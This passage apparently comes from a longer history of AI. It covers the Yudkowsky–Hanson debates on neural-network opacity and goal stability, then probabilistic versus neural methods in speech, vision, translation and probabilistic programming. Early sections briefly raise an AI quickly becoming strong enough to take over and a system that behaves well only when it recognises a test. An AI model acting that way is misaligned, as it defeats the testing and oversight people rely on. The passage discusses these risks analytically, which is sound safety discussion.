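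The two positions are compatible, since a complicated machine can approximate a simple rule. But Yudkowsky had moved from many principles towards one in about six years, which shows how hard his demand was to follow. Builders who wait until they understand intelligence need to know which account of it is right.

Hanson made a good guess that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humans already know, but he was wrong to call it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Language models inherit that knowledge from raw text, without the shared standards he expected developers to use.

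### Opaque networks and stable goals

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that nobody could invent a safe goal system at the last moment and attach it to a finished AI, so safety had to shape the choice of methods from the start. He considered neural networks a bad choice because users have no idea how they make decisions, and this opacity is hard to change.

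Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about a network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on photographs its builders had held back from training, but no better than chance when the army tried it. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. He noted that the story may be apocryphal, but the fault it describes is real. Detecting tanks and detecting cloudy weather would both have sorted the builders' photographs correctly, and the builders could not tell from the weights which one the network was doing.

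Yudkowsky's other requirement was that an AI that rewrites its own program must keep the same goal through every rewrite. Otherwise, its final version may pursue a goal its builders never intended. If the builders want a 99% chance that the goal survives 10,000 rewrites, and the risks are independent, each rewrite can have only about a one-in-a-million chance of losing the goal. Tests can hardly establish that the risk is so low. Even if it were one in a million, three million tests would have a 5% chance of showing no failure. The tests would also have to resemble the situations the AI later meets. He therefore wanted a design from which people could derive the AI's behaviour, as engineers do when they prove that a chip multiplies correctly.

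Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed giving machines the goal of human happiness, objected to a draft of the chapter. In the email exchange *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky argued that the problem affected the kinds of learning Hibbard wanted to use in general, and that one can always claim some other algorithm would avoid it without saying how. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not shown a general problem and was relying on primitive neural networks and on systems that could not tell a human from a smiley face. Hibbard was right about the example, since modern networks easily tell people from smileys. But better vision does not remove the general problem, because any set of training examples fits more than one rule.

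Yudkowsky also had a practical reason to prefer Bayesian networks. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) lists transparency among the qualities that algorithms need when they make decisions about people. In its example, a bank's program rejects black mortgage applicants more often than white ones, although it isn't given the applicants' race. If the program is a complicated neural network, the bank may never find out why. If it is a Bayesian network, an auditor might discover that it uses addresses as a stand-in for race. This advantage depends on people having chosen and named the variables. A large Bayesian network can also be hard to read if it has many latent variables that the program inferred and nobody named.

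### "More analyzable" and still opaque

In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", written the year the chapter came out, Yudkowsky called a neural network "more analyzable" than a logical program that depends on human operators, because more of its work happens inside the computer. The chapter compares networks with something else, which explains the apparent contradiction between the two texts.

In 2002 he had explained what was wrong with the logical programs. If someone replaced every word in such a database with a random label, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". An analyst can show the tank detector an empty forest on a cloudy day and discover that it reacts to clouds. The network contains more to study than the database does, even if reading its weights does not reveal what it has learned.

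A network's safety is best judged against a system whose behaviour people can predict in new situations. The analyst finds the fault only after thinking of the weather, and a more complex network may have faults that nobody thinks to test for. The two statements are therefore consistent, but a reader of the blog post alone would not have guessed that Yudkowsky considered networks too opaque to be safe.

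### What later systems leave open

Yudkowsky's safety claim was about AI that works without anyone understanding it, so the success of neural networks does not refute it. The builders of large networks can examine parts of them, but still cannot in general work out from the weights what a network will do in a new situation. High scores on translation or programming also do not show whether a system would keep its goal while rewriting itself.

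However, his remark that nobody could predict *any* good outcome from such an AI was too strong for ordinary use. Companies that test language models can predict fairly well how the models will behave on familiar tasks. Hanson thought this kind of evidence could be very useful even with advanced AI. He compared AI developers to owners of pit bulls, who should have to show that they can pay for any harm their dogs cause. Developers and their insurers would then test for dangerous behaviour and slow down when they found it.

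As Hanson understood him, Yudkowsky rejected this because he thought an AI too weak to notice could become strong enough to take over the world within weeks. Tests on the weak version would then reveal little about the goals of the strong one. If AI improves gradually and in public view, developers have more chances to find and correct mistakes. But they would still be relying on tests, and a system that can recognise a test could behave well only during the test.

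## Speech, vision and translation before and after 2012

When Yudkowsky published his essays in 2008, the best speech recognisers and translation programs relied on probability models. Neural networks replaced those models within about ten years and became dominant in computer vision as well. Researchers could measure the change on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of examples for comparing programs.

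### Hidden Markov models in speech

A speech recogniser starts with a recording and has to find the words. By Bayes' theorem, the most probable words are the ones that maximise

P(words) × p(sounds | words)

The first factor is the language model. A common version, the trigram model, predicts each word from the two before it and gets its probabilities by counting three-word sequences in a large collection of text. After "some chocolate", it makes "ice cream" far more probable than "I scream", though the two sound alike.

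The second factor is the acoustic model, and for decades this was usually a hidden Markov model. The program cuts the recording into short frames and describes the sound of each with a few dozen numbers. The model assumes that in every frame the speaker is in some state, such as the middle of an "ee". Nobody observes the states directly. Each state depends only on the previous one, and the numbers for a frame depend only on the state in that frame:

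P(states, frames) = product over t of P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × p(xₜ | sₜ)

This is a chain-shaped Bayesian network in which each frame has a latent variable with one observed child. The chain has no loops, so message passing is exact and fast.

Suppose a recording of "see" has three frames, and the word must begin in the state "s" and end in the state "ee". At each step, a speaker in "s" stays there with probability 0.6 or moves to "ee" with probability 0.4. A speaker who reaches "ee" stays there.

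| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with "s" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fit with "ee" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the vowel begins in frame 2, the product is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.115. If it begins in frame 3, the product is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.052. The two products add up to 0.167, so the probability that the vowel began in frame 2 is 0.115 / 0.167, or 69%. The sum also measures how well the whole recording fits the word "see", and the recogniser compares it with the sums for other words.

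The fits in the table came from Gaussian mixtures. A single bell curve cannot describe all the ways people pronounce a sound, so the model uses a weighted sum of several. Researchers trained these systems with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which uses the current model to compute how probable each state is in each frame, refits the model as if those probabilities were counts, and repeats. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), Hinton, Deng and colleagues called the introduction of this algorithm nearly four decades earlier the biggest single advance in speech recognition. One system they describe had 9,304 states with 40 bell curves each, or about 372,000 curves.

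### A neural network inside the Markov model

The first successful deep networks in speech replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. A network looked at several neighbouring frames at once and output a probability for each state of the Markov model. This is P(state | frames), but the Markov model needs p(frames | state). Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

p(frames | state) = P(state | frames) × p(frames) / P(state)

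The factor p(frames) is the same for every state, so the program can ignore it and divide the network's output by how common the state is. If the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and "s" a probability of 0.3, and silence makes up 30% of all frames and "s" only 3%, the scores are 2 and 10. The "s" therefore fits the sound five times better, even though the network gave silence the higher probability.

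Researchers had tried the combination twenty years earlier with a single hidden layer, but the gain was too small for it to replace the mixtures. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, tested a deep version on Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded telephone conversations. Their network had seven hidden layers and learned from 309 hours of speech. It reduced the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, from 27.4% to 18.5%. Several more elaborate mixture systems, used together and trained on nearly seven times as much speech, had reached 18.6%.

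Researchers also used the old mixture system to train the network, which required labels showing which state each frame belonged to. They got these labels by running the old system on recordings whose words they already knew.

Most later Switchboard results use a different test set, from 2000, and only results on the same test set are comparable. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reviews the earlier results on the 2000 set, and *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports Microsoft's.

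| Test set | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, Fisher calls | Gaussian mixtures, 2011 | 27.4% |
| 2003, Fisher calls | Seven-layer network, 2011 | 18.5% |
| 2000, Switchboard calls | Cambridge University, 2000 | 19.3% |
| 2000, Switchboard calls | Fairly simple neural systems, by 2015 | 12–14% |
| 2000, Switchboard calls | IBM, 2015 | 8.0% |
| 2000, Switchboard calls | Microsoft, 2016 | 5.8% |

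Professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% in the Microsoft test, and the team announced that its system had reached human parity. IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) disputed this a few months later. It reported a new record but found that expert transcribers, when asked for high-quality work, make fewer errors than Microsoft had reported. The dispute was over about one percentage point of error, on a task where the best mixture systems had misrecognized about one word in five.

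Microsoft's system still had separate acoustic and language models. The next step was to train one network end to end, from sound to text. In one method, the network gives each frame a probability for every letter and for a blank. The program then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. With three frames, and a dash for the blank, five sequences produce "no": nno, noo, no–, n–o and –no. Their probabilities add up to the probability of "no", and training increases this sum.

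Training no longer requires labelled frames, so the network doesn't need the mixture system to supply the labels. It also needs no model of how speakers produce sounds. The sum over spellings remains from the older method, since a program computes it by passing messages along a chain, much as in a hidden Markov model.

### Deep belief networks

Graphical models also helped deep learning get started. In the 2000s, networks with many layers were hard to train from random weights. Geoffrey Hinton, a long-standing advocate of neural networks, got around this by first treating the layers as a probability model. He published the method with Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh in *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets* in 2006.

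The main obstacle was that the possible causes of an observation depend on each other, as the burglary and the earthquake do once the alarm has rung. In a network with thousands of latent variables, computing their joint posterior is hopeless. The method avoids most of this by building the network from restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h. Each unit is on (1) or off (0), and

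P(v, h) is proportional to exp(Σ aᵢvᵢ + Σ bⱼhⱼ + Σ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ)

where a and b are constants for the units and w holds the weights between them. This is a graphical model whose links have no direction. No link connects two hidden units, so the hidden units are conditionally independent given the data:

P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = sigmoid(bⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ)

The right-hand side is the output of an ordinary sigmoid unit, so one pass through a neural layer gives the exact posterior for every hidden unit.

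To train the machine, a program sets the visible units to a real example, samples the hidden units, uses them to reconstruct the visible ones, and updates the hidden units again. A weight increases if its two units are on together more often with real data than with reconstructions, in proportion to the difference. The hidden layer's states then become the data for the next machine, and so on up the stack. The finished stack is a deep belief network. The 2006 paper's network had three hidden layers and gave a very good model of handwritten digits and their labels.

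In speech recognition, researchers used the deep belief network only to set starting weights. Hinton and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they could then "jettison the whole probabilistic framework" and train an ordinary network by backpropagation. On TIMIT, a small benchmark of American speech, a six-layer network's error rate in recognising individual sounds was 23.4% with random starting weights and 22.4% with weights from a deep belief network. On Switchboard, starting from a deep belief network accounted for less than one percentage point of a nine-point improvement, and the benefit shrank further with five or more hidden layers.

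Researchers soon dropped the procedure for tasks with plenty of labelled data. Its main contribution may have been to persuade people that deep networks were worth training. Hinton and colleagues still expected it to help with languages that had little labelled speech. Starting from weights learned on other data remained common, but learning those weights no longer required a graphical model.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

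In vision, the change came suddenly, at the ImageNet challenge. From 2010, programs in the challenge had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Each program could give five answers per photograph and made an error only if none matched the label. The organisers allowed five because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple.

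The leading entries before 2012 used hand-designed features. A program measured the edges and colours in many small patches of the image, summarised the measurements as a long list of numbers, and passed the list to a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums. One popular summary, the Fisher vector, comes from fitting a Gaussian mixture to the patches and recording how each image would shift the mixture's parameters. These programs thus made some use of probability, but they did not compute a posterior over explanations of the image, so their defeat is weaker evidence against probabilistic AI than the changes in speech recognition.

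AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, learned its features from the pixels. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so weights that detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. It had 60 million weights and ran on graphics processors. During training, the program switched off hidden units at random, which made the network less likely to memorise its examples.

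| Year | Winner | Error with five answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners, designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, convolutional network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet, convolutional network | 2.25% |

The figures up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The runner-up in 2012 used Fisher vectors and had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly higher than the previous year's winner, so hand-designed features had stopped improving just when AlexNet appeared. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used convolutional networks. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

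*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with a 4.94% error rate on the ImageNet challenge, compared with 5.1% for a person who had practised on the images. The paper called the network the first to beat people on the challenge, but warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Many of the person's errors involved fine distinctions, such as those among 120 breeds of dog, or categories the person had forgotten were available.

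### Deformable part models and R-CNN

Experts at the 2012 ImageNet workshop argued about how much AlexNet's victory meant. Naming the object in a photograph is easier than detection, which also requires drawing a box around each object. The leading detectors of the time were closer to graphical models than AlexNet was.

A deformable part model describes an object as a whole plus several parts that can move. A bicycle has two wheels and a frame, and the wheels are roughly, but not exactly, where the model expects them. The score for a bicycle at a given place is

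score = fit of the whole + Σ max over positions of (fit of the part − cost of displacement)

Suppose that the image matches a wheel with strength 1 at the expected position and with strength 3.5 two steps to the right. If the program subtracts a penalty of half the squared distance, the displaced wheel scores 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, which is higher than 1, so the program places the wheel there. A squared penalty corresponds to the logarithm of a bell curve, so the model in effect has a prior for where each part should be. The positions of the parts are latent variables, and each is linked only to the whole, so with eight parts and 1,000 possible positions for each, the program needs to consider 8,000 placements instead of 1,000^8. Its builders usually trained it to separate objects from background, not as a full probability model of images.

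Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, tested whether AlexNet's features would help with detection. Their program, R-CNN, works in four steps:

1. A standard program proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that may contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region into a square of 227 by 227 pixels.
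3. A convolutional network like AlexNet turns the square into 4,096 numbers.
4. A linear classifier for each kind of object scores these numbers, and the program removes overlapping duplicates.

The benchmark, PASCAL VOC, has twenty kinds of object. Its measure, mean average precision, is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 100%. On the 2010 test, the deformable part model scored 33.4% and R-CNN scored 53.7%. The previous best detector on the leaderboard, which combined part models with a program for outlining objects, had scored 40.4%.

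R-CNN had an advantage in data, because its network had first trained on the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Further training on the small PASCAL set added eight points. Comparing R-CNN with a detector from Amsterdam is a fairer test of the features, because both used the same region proposals. The Amsterdam detector, which used hand-designed features, scored 35.1%, against 50.2% for R-CNN without its final box-correction step.

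The gains also varied greatly between objects. For dogs, precision rose from 17.8% with part models to 70.0%, and for cats from 27.0% to 69.9%. For bicycles it rose only from 53.8% to 65.8%, and for bottles it hardly changed, from 35.5% to 35.9%. A fixed set of parts with preferred positions probably describes cats and dogs badly because they curl up, stretch and face every direction, while bottles and bicycles keep their shape.

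### From the noisy channel to neural translation

Translation programs of the 2000s applied the same rule as speech recognisers. To translate a French sentence f, a program chooses the English sentence e that maximises

P(e) × P(f | e)

This is the noisy-channel rule. It treats the French sentence as a garbled version of an English one, which the program has to recover. Splitting the problem in two helps because a program can learn P(e), a model of English, from any English text, and only P(f | e) requires texts that exist in both languages.

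The French sentence "J'ai froid" translates word for word as "I have cold". A simple model of French given English might assign the French sentence a probability of 0.02 given "I have cold" and 0.005 given "I am cold". But "I am cold" is much more common in English. If its probability is one in ten million and that of "I have cold" is one in a billion, multiplying the two probabilities for each sentence gives 5 × 10^(−10) for "I am cold" and 2 × 10^(−11) for "I have cold", so the correct translation scores 25 times higher.

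Working systems translated phrases instead of single words. They also departed from the exact rule, as Norvig had told Yudkowsky Google's system did. Developers first added neural networks to these systems as components, much as they had with speech recognisers. For a long time, systems made only of neural networks did worse. On a standard English-to-French test, an early one scored 31.5 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, while a phrase-based system scored 37.0.

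Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, described the network that overtook Google's phrase-based system. An encoder with eight layers turns each piece of the source sentence into a list of numbers. A decoder, also with eight layers, writes the translation one piece at a time. Before each step, a mechanism called attention decides which parts of the source matter most. It gives every source piece a score sₜ and takes a weighted average of their numbers xₜ:

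weight of piece t = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(s), and average = Σ weightₜ × xₜ

With three pieces and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 79% and the others about 11% each.

The decoder then outputs a probability for every possible next piece, so the probability of a whole translation is

P(e | f) = product over i of P(eᵢ | e₁, ..., eᵢ₋₁, f)

This is Jaynes's product rule, applied one piece at a time. Google's engineers had dropped the noisy-channel model, with its separate model of how English turns into French, but their network still ranked translations by probability.

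For six directions of translation, fluent speakers of both languages rated translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
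| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Wu and colleagues summarised this as a 60% reduction in translation errors, but the percentages in the last column show how much of the gap in ratings between the phrase-based system and a human translator the network closed, not how many errors it removed. The ratings themselves rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The improvement was consistent across languages, but the test used isolated and fairly simple sentences, and even the human translations scored well below 6.

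The automatic measure, BLEU, could also mislead. When the team trained its English-to-French network further to raise its BLEU score, the score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. The team left this extra training out of the network it tested for production.

### Topic models, word vectors and transformers

For sorting and exploring documents, the best-known graphical model was latent Dirichlet allocation, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It describes an imaginary way of writing a collection of documents:

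1. For each topic, choose a probability for every word in the vocabulary.
2. For each document, choose what share of it belongs to each topic.
3. For each word in the document, pick a topic at random according to those shares.
4. Pick the word at random according to that topic's probabilities.

The choices in the first two steps come from Dirichlet distributions, which are probability distributions over sets of proportions that add up to 1. With suitable settings, they favour documents that are mostly about a few topics.

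Inference works backwards from the words to the topics. Suppose the word "bank" has probability 0.03 in a topic about money and 0.01 in a topic about rivers. In a document divided equally between the two, an occurrence of "bank" comes from the money topic with probability 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 75%. If the document is 80% about rivers, the probability is 0.2 × 0.03 / (0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 43%. In practice, the program has to estimate the topics and their shares of each document together, which requires approximation.

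A person can read the result, because each topic is a list of words with probabilities. But the model ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same document.

Word vectors, which became popular in 2013, came from networks that learn to predict a word from its neighbours. Each word gets a list of a few hundred numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The numbers don't correspond to topics that anyone could name, and "bank" has the same list in every sentence. Transformers, which date from 2017 and are the basis of large language models, give "bank" different numbers in different contexts. They use attention between the words of a text to update each word's numbers over many layers, so the numbers for "bank" come to depend on nearby words such as "river" or "loan".

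The shift from topic models to transformers is harder to measure by error rate than the changes in speech and vision, because people used topic models mostly to see what a collection of documents contained, and there is no agreed right answer to that. Transformers overtook topic models mainly by making other tasks possible, such as answering questions and writing, for which a model that ignores word order is useless.

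### Where graphical models held on

Graphical models remained useful where people already know how the data arise. One example is a robot finding its position on a map of a circular corridor, which has ten positions and doors at positions 1, 2 and 5. The robot's sensor reports a door with probability 0.9 at a door and 0.1 elsewhere. If all ten positions are equally likely at first and the sensor reports a door, each of the three door positions has a posterior probability of 0.9 / (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1) = 26%. The robot then moves one position forward, and the sensor reports a door again. Only position 2 fits both reports well, and its probability rises to 66%.

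Robot localisation can be treated as a hidden Markov model in which the hidden state is the robot's position. On a real map, a program usually represents the posterior by a few thousand guesses of the position, called particles. It moves them along with the robot and keeps or discards them according to how well they match the sensor readings. In 2025 the main navigation package for ROS 2, a widely used set of robotics software, still included this method. Neural networks are now common for recognising what a robot's camera sees, but the robot's position is only a few numbers, related to the map by simple geometry.

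In genetics, the laws of inheritance supply many of the probability tables. If both parents carry one copy of a gene for a recessive disease, a child has a 1/4 chance of inheriting two copies, 1/2 of one and 1/4 of none. A child without the disease cannot have two, so the chance of being a carrier is 2/3. Suppose a test detects 90% of carriers and never gives a false alarm. After a negative result, the chance is

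(2/3 × 0.1) / (2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3) = 17%

A family tree is a Bayesian network in which such calculations pass from relative to relative. Geneticists also use hidden Markov models to fill in unread parts of a person's genome. The hidden state is the reference genome that each stretch most resembles. Neural networks have taken over some tasks here too, but the older models can be part of the same system. For example, AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein shapes, relies on lists of related proteins, which search programs find partly with hidden Markov models.

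The third stronghold was statistics with little data. Suppose death rates after an operation average 10% across hospitals and, given how much they vary, knowing this is worth about as much as having records of 20 patients, two of whom died. If a new hospital has had no deaths among five patients, its estimated rate is (2 + 0) / (20 + 5) = 8%, rather than zero. If it has had none among 500, the estimate is 2/520, or 0.4%. A hierarchical model does this for all the hospitals at once and estimates from the data how much their death rates vary.

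Neural networks are now used in this area too. TabPFN, a transformer for small tables of data, was described in Nature in January 2025. It learned from millions of artificial tables and can predict missing values in a new one without further training. It might predict well which of the hospitals' patients will survive. But an inspector who wants to know whether one hospital is really more dangerous than another needs an estimate of each hospital's rate and its uncertainty, which the hierarchical model provides directly.

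## Probabilistic programming from 2008 to 2020

Graphical models remained in use where people knew how their data arose, but using one took more than that knowledge. In 2008, someone who built a new kind of model usually also had to write its inference code by hand. Probabilistic programming aimed to make this unnecessary. The user writes a program that simulates the data, and a general-purpose engine infers the latent variables from the real data.

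### A model written as a program

Suppose the grass is wet in the morning and someone wants to know whether it rained. The program could be:

```
rain      = flip(0.2)
sprinkler = flip(0.5)
wet       = (rain and flip(0.9)) or (sprinkler and flip(0.8))
observe wet
return rain
```

Here flip(0.2) returns true with probability 0.2. The first two lines draw the latent variables, with rain on one night in five and the sprinkler running on half of nights on average. The third line generates the data, with rain wetting the grass 90% of the time and the sprinkler 80%. The fourth line conditions on what the person saw, and the last line is the question.

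The simplest engine uses rejection sampling, the simulate-and-discard method described earlier for Bayesian networks. Here it keeps only the runs with wet grass and counts how often it rained in them. In 1,000 runs, the expected numbers are:

| | Runs | Runs with wet grass |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 100 | 98 |
| Rain only | 100 | 90 |
| Sprinkler only | 400 | 320 |
| Neither | 400 | 0 |

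It rained in 188 of the 508 runs that remain, so the posterior probability of rain is 37%.

This works for any program that finishes, but if the data are twenty mornings of records and a run matches each one about half the time, only about one run in a million matches all twenty. If the data include a temperature of 18.37 degrees, almost no run will match it.

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids starting again each time. It takes a run that already fits the evidence and makes small random changes to it. The most common version, Metropolis-Hastings, compares states by a score, which is the probability of the state multiplied by the probability of the evidence in that state:

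- Rain and sprinkler: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.098
- Rain only: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.090
- Sprinkler only: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.320
- Neither: 0

At each step, the engine picks rain or sprinkler at random and proposes flipping its value. It always accepts a change that raises the score, and accepts one that lowers it with probability equal to the new score divided by the old. Otherwise it stays in the same state. From "sprinkler only", it accepts adding rain 0.098/0.320 = 31% of the time, but it always accepts the reverse change. It therefore spends about 3.3 times as long in "sprinkler only" as in "rain and sprinkler", which is the ratio of their scores. In the long run, 37% of its steps are in states with rain, as before.

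The engine used only ratios of scores, so it never had to compute their total of 0.508. In a large model, that total is a sum over more combinations than any computer can list. But the chain can get stuck. If every route between two good explanations begins with a change to a state 100,000 times less probable, the engine accepts that change about once in 100,000 attempts. Until then, its answers leave out one of the explanations.

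### Church

Thrun's CES had already let a variable hold a probability distribution, and statisticians had used a language called BUGS for Bayesian networks since the 1990s. Church, which came out of MIT in 2008, could describe far more models because it was a complete programming language, a version of Lisp. A program could call itself or create new variables as it ran, so the user did not have to fix the number of variables in advance. The paper *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012; first appeared in 2008) also showed that a rejection sampler takes only a few lines of the language.

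Church can store the result of a random choice and reuse it, so if it rains on day 2 in one part of a program, it rains on day 2 in every other part. The user can therefore write rain as a function of the day, and the same few lines cover any number of days. This partly answers Chapman's objection that a Bayesian network covers only one case.

The wet-grass program is also easy to extend to the case where nobody knows how often it rains or how often the sprinkler runs. The user replaces the two fixed frequencies with random draws in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the grass is wet on day 2, the probability that it rained that day is 70%. If the user adds that on day 1 it rained and the sprinkler was off, the probability rises to 87%, because this observation makes it more likely that rain is common and the sprinkler rarely runs. The engine estimates the frequencies and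 the probability of rain in the same inference.

Goodman and colleagues treated planning as inference. In one example, a player tries to get past square 5, but moving on a red light carries a 70% chance of going back to the start. The program picks actions at random, conditions on winning, and uses the posterior for the first action as the plan. The player moves on red most often near the start, where there is little to lose, and less often close to the goal.

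For harder problems, Church used Metropolis-Hastings on a record of every random choice in a run. The engine redrew one choice and updated everything that depended on it. If the new value made the program take a different branch of an "if" statement, the engine had to run new code and correct the acceptance probability. Goodman and colleagues admitted that their implementation was not yet efficient enough for typical machine learning.

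### The discussion on LessWrong

A 2010 LessWrong post, also titled *Church*, introduced the language to the rationalists. Its author called inferring distributions from data "the necessary building block of AI" and saw a sign that the idea was practical in the company Church's founders had already started to build probabilistic computers. The post described Church as replacing a computer's logic gates with random circuits, and a commenter replied that this confused a language with a way of building hardware. The confusion is understandable, because *Natively Probabilistic Computation* (Mansinghka 2009), an MIT thesis, had covered both.

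The comments were more skeptical than the post. One commenter wrote that separating the model from the inference "seems like a terrible idea", because people make inference feasible by exploiting a model's particular features, and often choose a worse model so that they can do this. Someone who knew the field agreed that automatically making complex models tractable was mostly an open problem.

Another commenter had found that even a linear model with twenty parameters could require expert knowledge of Markov chain Monte Carlo, and expected general programs to "get very slow very fast". The person who replied conceded that universal inference methods were very limited, but said that for the moment they offered clarity and let people try a complicated model without writing its inference code, even if the answers came slowly. New methods that followed the slope of the posterior when the variables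 were continuous also came up in the exchange, and these turned out to matter most.

### Why general engines stayed slow

The hardness results for Bayesian networks also apply to probabilistic programs, but the more common problem is the one the first sceptic described: a general-purpose inference engine can miss structure that makes a model easy to solve. For example, a hidden Markov model with three states and 1,000 frames has 3^1,000 possible state sequences, and message passing sums over all of them with about 9,000 multiplications. An engine that changes one random choice at a time ignores the chain structure and may need a very long run to give a rough answer to the same question.

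Large data sets add to the computing time. A standard sampler has to go through all the data at every step. With a million records, drawing 2,000 samples at 30 steps each takes 60 billion calculations of how well a record fits the model. Neural network training, by contrast, can update the weights after each batch of about a hundred examples.

### Stan

Andrew Gelman, Bob Carpenter and colleagues released Stan in 2012. They gave up some of Church's generality to make it faster. Its samplers work only on continuous unknowns, such as a death rate or the effect of a drug. If a model contains discrete ones, the user has to sum over them in the program.

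In return, Stan can use the slope of the posterior, which it calculates by the same kind of backward pass as backpropagation. Its method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats the posterior as a landscape in which probable values lie low. The engine gives a ball a random push, lets it roll without friction, and takes the place where it stops as the next proposal. The ball's energy is

E = −log P(x, data) + m²/2

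where x is its position and m its momentum. The engine accepts the proposal with probability e^(−increase in E), or always if E has not increased. A real ball would keep exactly the same energy, so the only increase comes from simulating the movement in small steps.

For a bell curve around zero with variance 1, the first term of the energy is x²/2, ignoring a constant. A ball at x = 1 with momentum 0.5 has energy 0.625. After a step of length 0.1, it is at 1.045 with momentum 0.398, and its energy is 0.6251, so the chance of acceptance is about 99.99%. Many such steps in a row can move the ball a long way while keeping that chance high.

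This makes a large difference when the posterior is long and narrow, which is common when two unknowns can compensate for each other. Suppose it is 100 times as long as it is wide. A random walk with steps as long as the width takes about 100² = 10,000 steps to get from one end to the other, while a ball that keeps its direction takes about 100. Earlier users had to choose how long to let the ball roll. If they stopped it too soon, the method became a random walk again, and if they let it roll too long, it could return to where it began. Matthew Hoffman and Gelman's "No-U-Turn" sampler, which Stan adopted, stops the ball when its path starts to double back.

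Stan became a standard tool in applied statistics because it suits the problems statisticians have. A typical model has between ten and a few thousand continuous unknowns and a modest amount of data. The researcher needs to know how uncertain the answer is and can wait an hour to get it. The hierarchical model for hospital death rates takes a dozen or so lines, and an inspector can add the patients' ages to it without changing the inference algorithm.

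Stan also helps people notice when inference has failed. It normally runs several chains from different starting points, and if their results differ, the user knows not to trust them. Researchers can write a model as a one-line formula in packages such as brms, which translate it into Stan. Facebook's forecasting tool Prophet used Stan to fit its models. In 2020, a team at Imperial College London used Stan to estimate how far lockdowns and other measures had slowed Covid-19 in eleven European countries.

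### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the agency behind the Grand Challenge, announced a programme called Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning (PPAML) in March (DARPA, 2013), complaining that every new application of machine learning required "a Herculean effort". The programme's manager, Kathleen Fisher, hoped to do for machine learning what high-level programming languages had done for software fifty years earlier, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *DARPA Envisions the Future of Machine Learning* (2013). The aim was for experts in other subjects to be able to use machine learning without becoming experts in it too.

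DARPA's *Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning* lists the programme's objectives as shorter code, lower costs, less need for expertise, and models that combine more subject knowledge. DARPA also wanted applications to give more accurate results from less data. The programme was to run for 46 months and paid for new languages and engines, including one from the contractor Charles River Analytics.

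Machine learning became much easier to use in those years, mostly through neural network libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. Like probabilistic programming languages, these libraries let a user describe a model and leave the calculus to the software. This was easier to automate than probabilistic inference because the software only had to compute gradients, not find a posterior.

### Pyro and Gen

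Later languages borrowed from those libraries. Uber's AI laboratory released Pyro in 2017 and built it on PyTorch. Pyro can run Stan's kind of sampler, but it is designed mainly for variational inference, which replaces sampling by optimisation. The user chooses a family of simple distributions q for the latent variables z, and the engine adjusts q to maximise

average under q of [log P(z, x) − log q(z)]

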